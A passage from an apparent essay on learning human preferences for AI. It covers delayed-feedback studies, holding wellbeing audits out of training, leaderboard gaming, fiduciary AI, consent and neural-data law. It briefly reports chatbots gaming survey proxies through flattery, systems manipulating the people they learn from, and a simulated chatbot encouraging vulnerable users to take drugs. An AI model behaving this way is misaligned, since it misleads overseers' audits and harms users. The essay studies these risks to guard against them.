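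Developers can wait for real consequences instead of using a simulator. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again when they open an email on a similar subject, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 cases and rose in 8.

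Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045). If the measures were independent and nothing had really changed, at least one would look significant about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general decline. The interviews are more informative. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. That participant's later judgement was clearly better informed. Another participant said the repeated surveys had made them more wary of flattery, so other ratings may have changed partly because of the questions.

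*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also proposes learning from later actions, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. A return is itself a choice, so even someone who wants to learn from choices alone could accept it as evidence. It is also less likely than a rating to reflect politeness. But many bad outcomes, such as a false belief or a wasted evening, involve nothing the user can return or cancel.

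### Keeping a signal for the audit

Anderson and colleagues would first use people's follow-up answers to evaluate chatbots, and would train chatbots on the answers only after researchers had validated them. Some answers arguably should never be used for training.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this case for tests of whether an AI pursues the aims its developers intended, and the same arithmetic applies to a wellbeing survey. Suppose 10% of a company's ideas for training a chatbot produce one that is good for its users, and the survey passes 90% of the good chatbots and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 chatbots, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so half of the passing chatbots are good. On average, the company would have to train between five and six chatbots to get one that passes.

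If the company instead trains every chatbot to pass, the bad ones may learn to get good survey answers without helping people any more. In the worst case, all of them pass but still only 10% are good. Discarding a chatbot that fails doesn't teach it how to pass, so a measure stays informative for longer if developers keep it out of training.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training chatbots on the survey meant to test them might also produce more good ones. If it raised the share of good chatbots from 10% to 60%, the company would do better to train on the survey, even if every chatbot then passed and the survey could no longer distinguish good ones from bad. The case for training on it is also stronger when the company can make only one attempt. The choice depends on whether it is easier for a chatbot to help people or to influence their answers. Influencing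 the answer is often easier for something like a thumbs up, so it seems wise to keep a better measure out of training and use it for testing.

A company that adjusts its chatbot after each failed audit and tries again is slowly training on the audit by hand. Some of the apparent improvement will be luck. If 20 versions are equally good, and the survey measures each with a standard error of 0.1 points, the highest-scoring one will on average look about 0.19 points better than it is.

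*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to limit this kind of error. Analysts never see the held-out data. When they test a result, a program compares it with the result from the held-out data. If the two are close, the program reports only that they are. Otherwise, it reports the held-out result with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little that analysts can safely run a very large number of checks, as long as not too many fail.

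This protects the company from being misled by chance results, as does surveying new people each time. But neither measure helps if flattery improves the survey answers, because flattery will mislead a new group of users too.

Developers can raise their scores on a measure by using it repeatedly, as research on Chatbot Arena's public votes shows. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. The site let some developers test several versions and publish only the best score. In a simulation, picking the best of 10 variants raised the expected score by about 100 points, a gap at which the higher-scoring model should win about 64% of votes. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

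Several of Singh and colleagues worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their recommendations make sense for wellbeing audits too. They want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a developer can test privately, for example to three at a time. A company could similarly have an outside group run its survey, report every attempt, and tell the developers only whether they passed.

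An audit can also be less intrusive than training. By the earlier calculation, about 140 volunteers per version would be enough to detect a half-point difference in regret, whereas a system that adapts to each user needs data from everyone who uses it. The volunteers may not be typical, but nobody else has to wear a sensor or answer questions about their life.

### Correcting people by their own words or by their bodies

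Suppose a viewer says that an evening of videos was relaxing, but their wristband suggests that they were tense. A learner that follows the wristband overrides the viewer's account of their own experience. If the viewer instead says they wish they had stopped at ten, and the learner offers a shorter feed the next night, it acts on one of the viewer's judgements over another. This seems more respectful because the wish, unlike a pulse, is a view that the viewer can explain, qualify or take back.

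Whether a signal comes from a survey or a sensor seems to matter less than who decided it should count and whether the person it describes can overrule it. Using people's own words can still be paternalistic. A platform that locks the app at ten because of last week's survey treats an old answer as binding, even if the viewer has good reasons to continue tonight. Using a sensor can be respectful if the person asked for it. Someone who often misses the signs of their own stress might want an app to act on their heart rate, and someone who can't speak might depend on a brain decoder. If the person hasn't decided that a signal should count, the learner should follow their words.

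In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) draw on fiduciary law, which requires people such as doctors and trustees to serve someone else's interests with loyalty and care. They argue that a user's consent isn't enough to meet this duty. Few people read the terms they accept, and a system that learns from clicks can also learn to present a screen so that people agree without understanding.

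Lawyers disagree about whether a loyal fiduciary should obey instructions or use its own judgement to serve the person's best interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer the use of judgement for complex systems, because no user can give complete instructions. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a short time in case someone deleted them by accident.

Benthall and Shekman would combine several kinds of evidence about a person's interests. Behaviour is a doubtful guide because people may want a fiduciary when they can't act in their own best interests. Stated preferences change with the wording of the question. Measures of wellbeing avoid some of these problems but also reflect many things other than the service, so they are most useful as a supplement. Benthall and Shekman also advise against letting the system keep learning its reward while it is running, since this gives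 it a chance to manipulate the people it learns from.

A duty to serve someone's best interests could become an excuse for controlling them. Suppose another hour of videos tonight gives a viewer 5 points, and being tired tomorrow takes away 8. If the viewer counts tomorrow's points at half their value, watching is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so they continue. A more patient adviser who counts them at 90% gets 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 and recommends stopping. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary system might advise people using their own tastes but more patience than they have. The designer would have to choose the 90%, and a system that enforced its advice would impose that choice on everyone.

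It helps that fiduciary duties apply only to a particular role. A video app's duty to its viewers wouldn't extend to managing their marriages. Anderson and colleagues add other protections, including a duty for companies to disclose what each mode of a chatbot aims at. They admit that letting people opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can steer people. A name like "wellbeing mode", for example, could make people reluctant to turn it off. They want companies to audit defaults and labels too.

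### Consent to a signal that people can't control

People cannot easily withhold an involuntary signal, so once the sensor is on they have no further chance to decide what to reveal. The recording may also contain more than they agreed to share. EEG collected to detect errors may show that the wearer is drowsy or has epilepsy, and a camera that reads one person's face may record everyone else in the room.

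Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys carry privacy risks, and say companies should make the surveys voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already influence people's lives by training on engagement, without checking the long-term effects. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks current practice is harmless, but it doesn't justify collecting more data than an audit needs.

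Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked for consent one event at a time. Their extension stored participants' browsing history on their own computers. When the researchers requested a second rating, they also asked whether participants would share the relevant history from between the two ratings. A wristband could similarly store its readings and request the wearer's permission each evening before the learner uses them. It could also run the decoder on the device and send only the result, though a result such as "probably annoyed at 9:40" is still private.

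Consent is harder to withdraw after training. A company can delete someone's recordings, but that doesn't automatically remove what a model has learned from them. People also consent less freely when an employer or school asks, because refusing may have bad consequences.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even when people consent. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rate, but not to inferences from the content of written text. They also interpret the medical exception narrowly, so it doesn't allow employers to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires those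 who use it to tell people that it is being used on them.

The Act counts surprise and satisfaction as emotions but treats pain and fatigue as physical states. A system that detects a tired driver therefore falls outside the ban. A factory robot that learns from its operators' error-related potentials is a borderline case, because it is unclear whether noticing an error counts as surprise. The EEG system that replaced images when viewers were dissatisfied would be harder to defend in an office, because it responds to a lack of satisfaction.

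UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. It covers brain data, as well as other data, such as eye movements, when used to infer mental states. The recommendation is not binding, so it protects people only where governments or companies put it into practice.

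In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The differences between these laws matter for systems that learn preferences. Colorado generally requires consent, but only for neural data that a company uses or intends to use to identify people, so its law may not cover a decoder used only to reward a robot. California lets people limit how companies use neural data, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Connecticut covers measurements of the central nervous system, while the other three states also cover measurements of the peripheral nerves. Montana excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate.

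| Signal | EU ban at work and in education | UNESCO recommendation | US state neural-data laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, purchases and viewing time | Generally no | Generally no | No |
| Ratings and survey answers | No | Generally no | No |
| Facial expression or voice | Yes, if used to infer emotion | Yes, if used to infer mental states | No |
| Pulse or skin response | Yes, if used to infer emotion | Yes, if used to infer mental states | Mostly no, with some unclear cases |
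| EEG, including error-related potentials | Yes, if used to infer emotion | Yes | Yes, subject to each state's conditions |

These rules mostly depend on how a company obtains the information rather than how its system uses it. An employer's chatbot that infers from typed messages that someone is miserable would fall outside both the EU ban and the state neural-data laws. General privacy laws may still apply to the messages, and the AI Act separately bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, whatever data was used to train the system. But the simulated chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs needed only text and ratings, so a company could create that risk without using any sensors.
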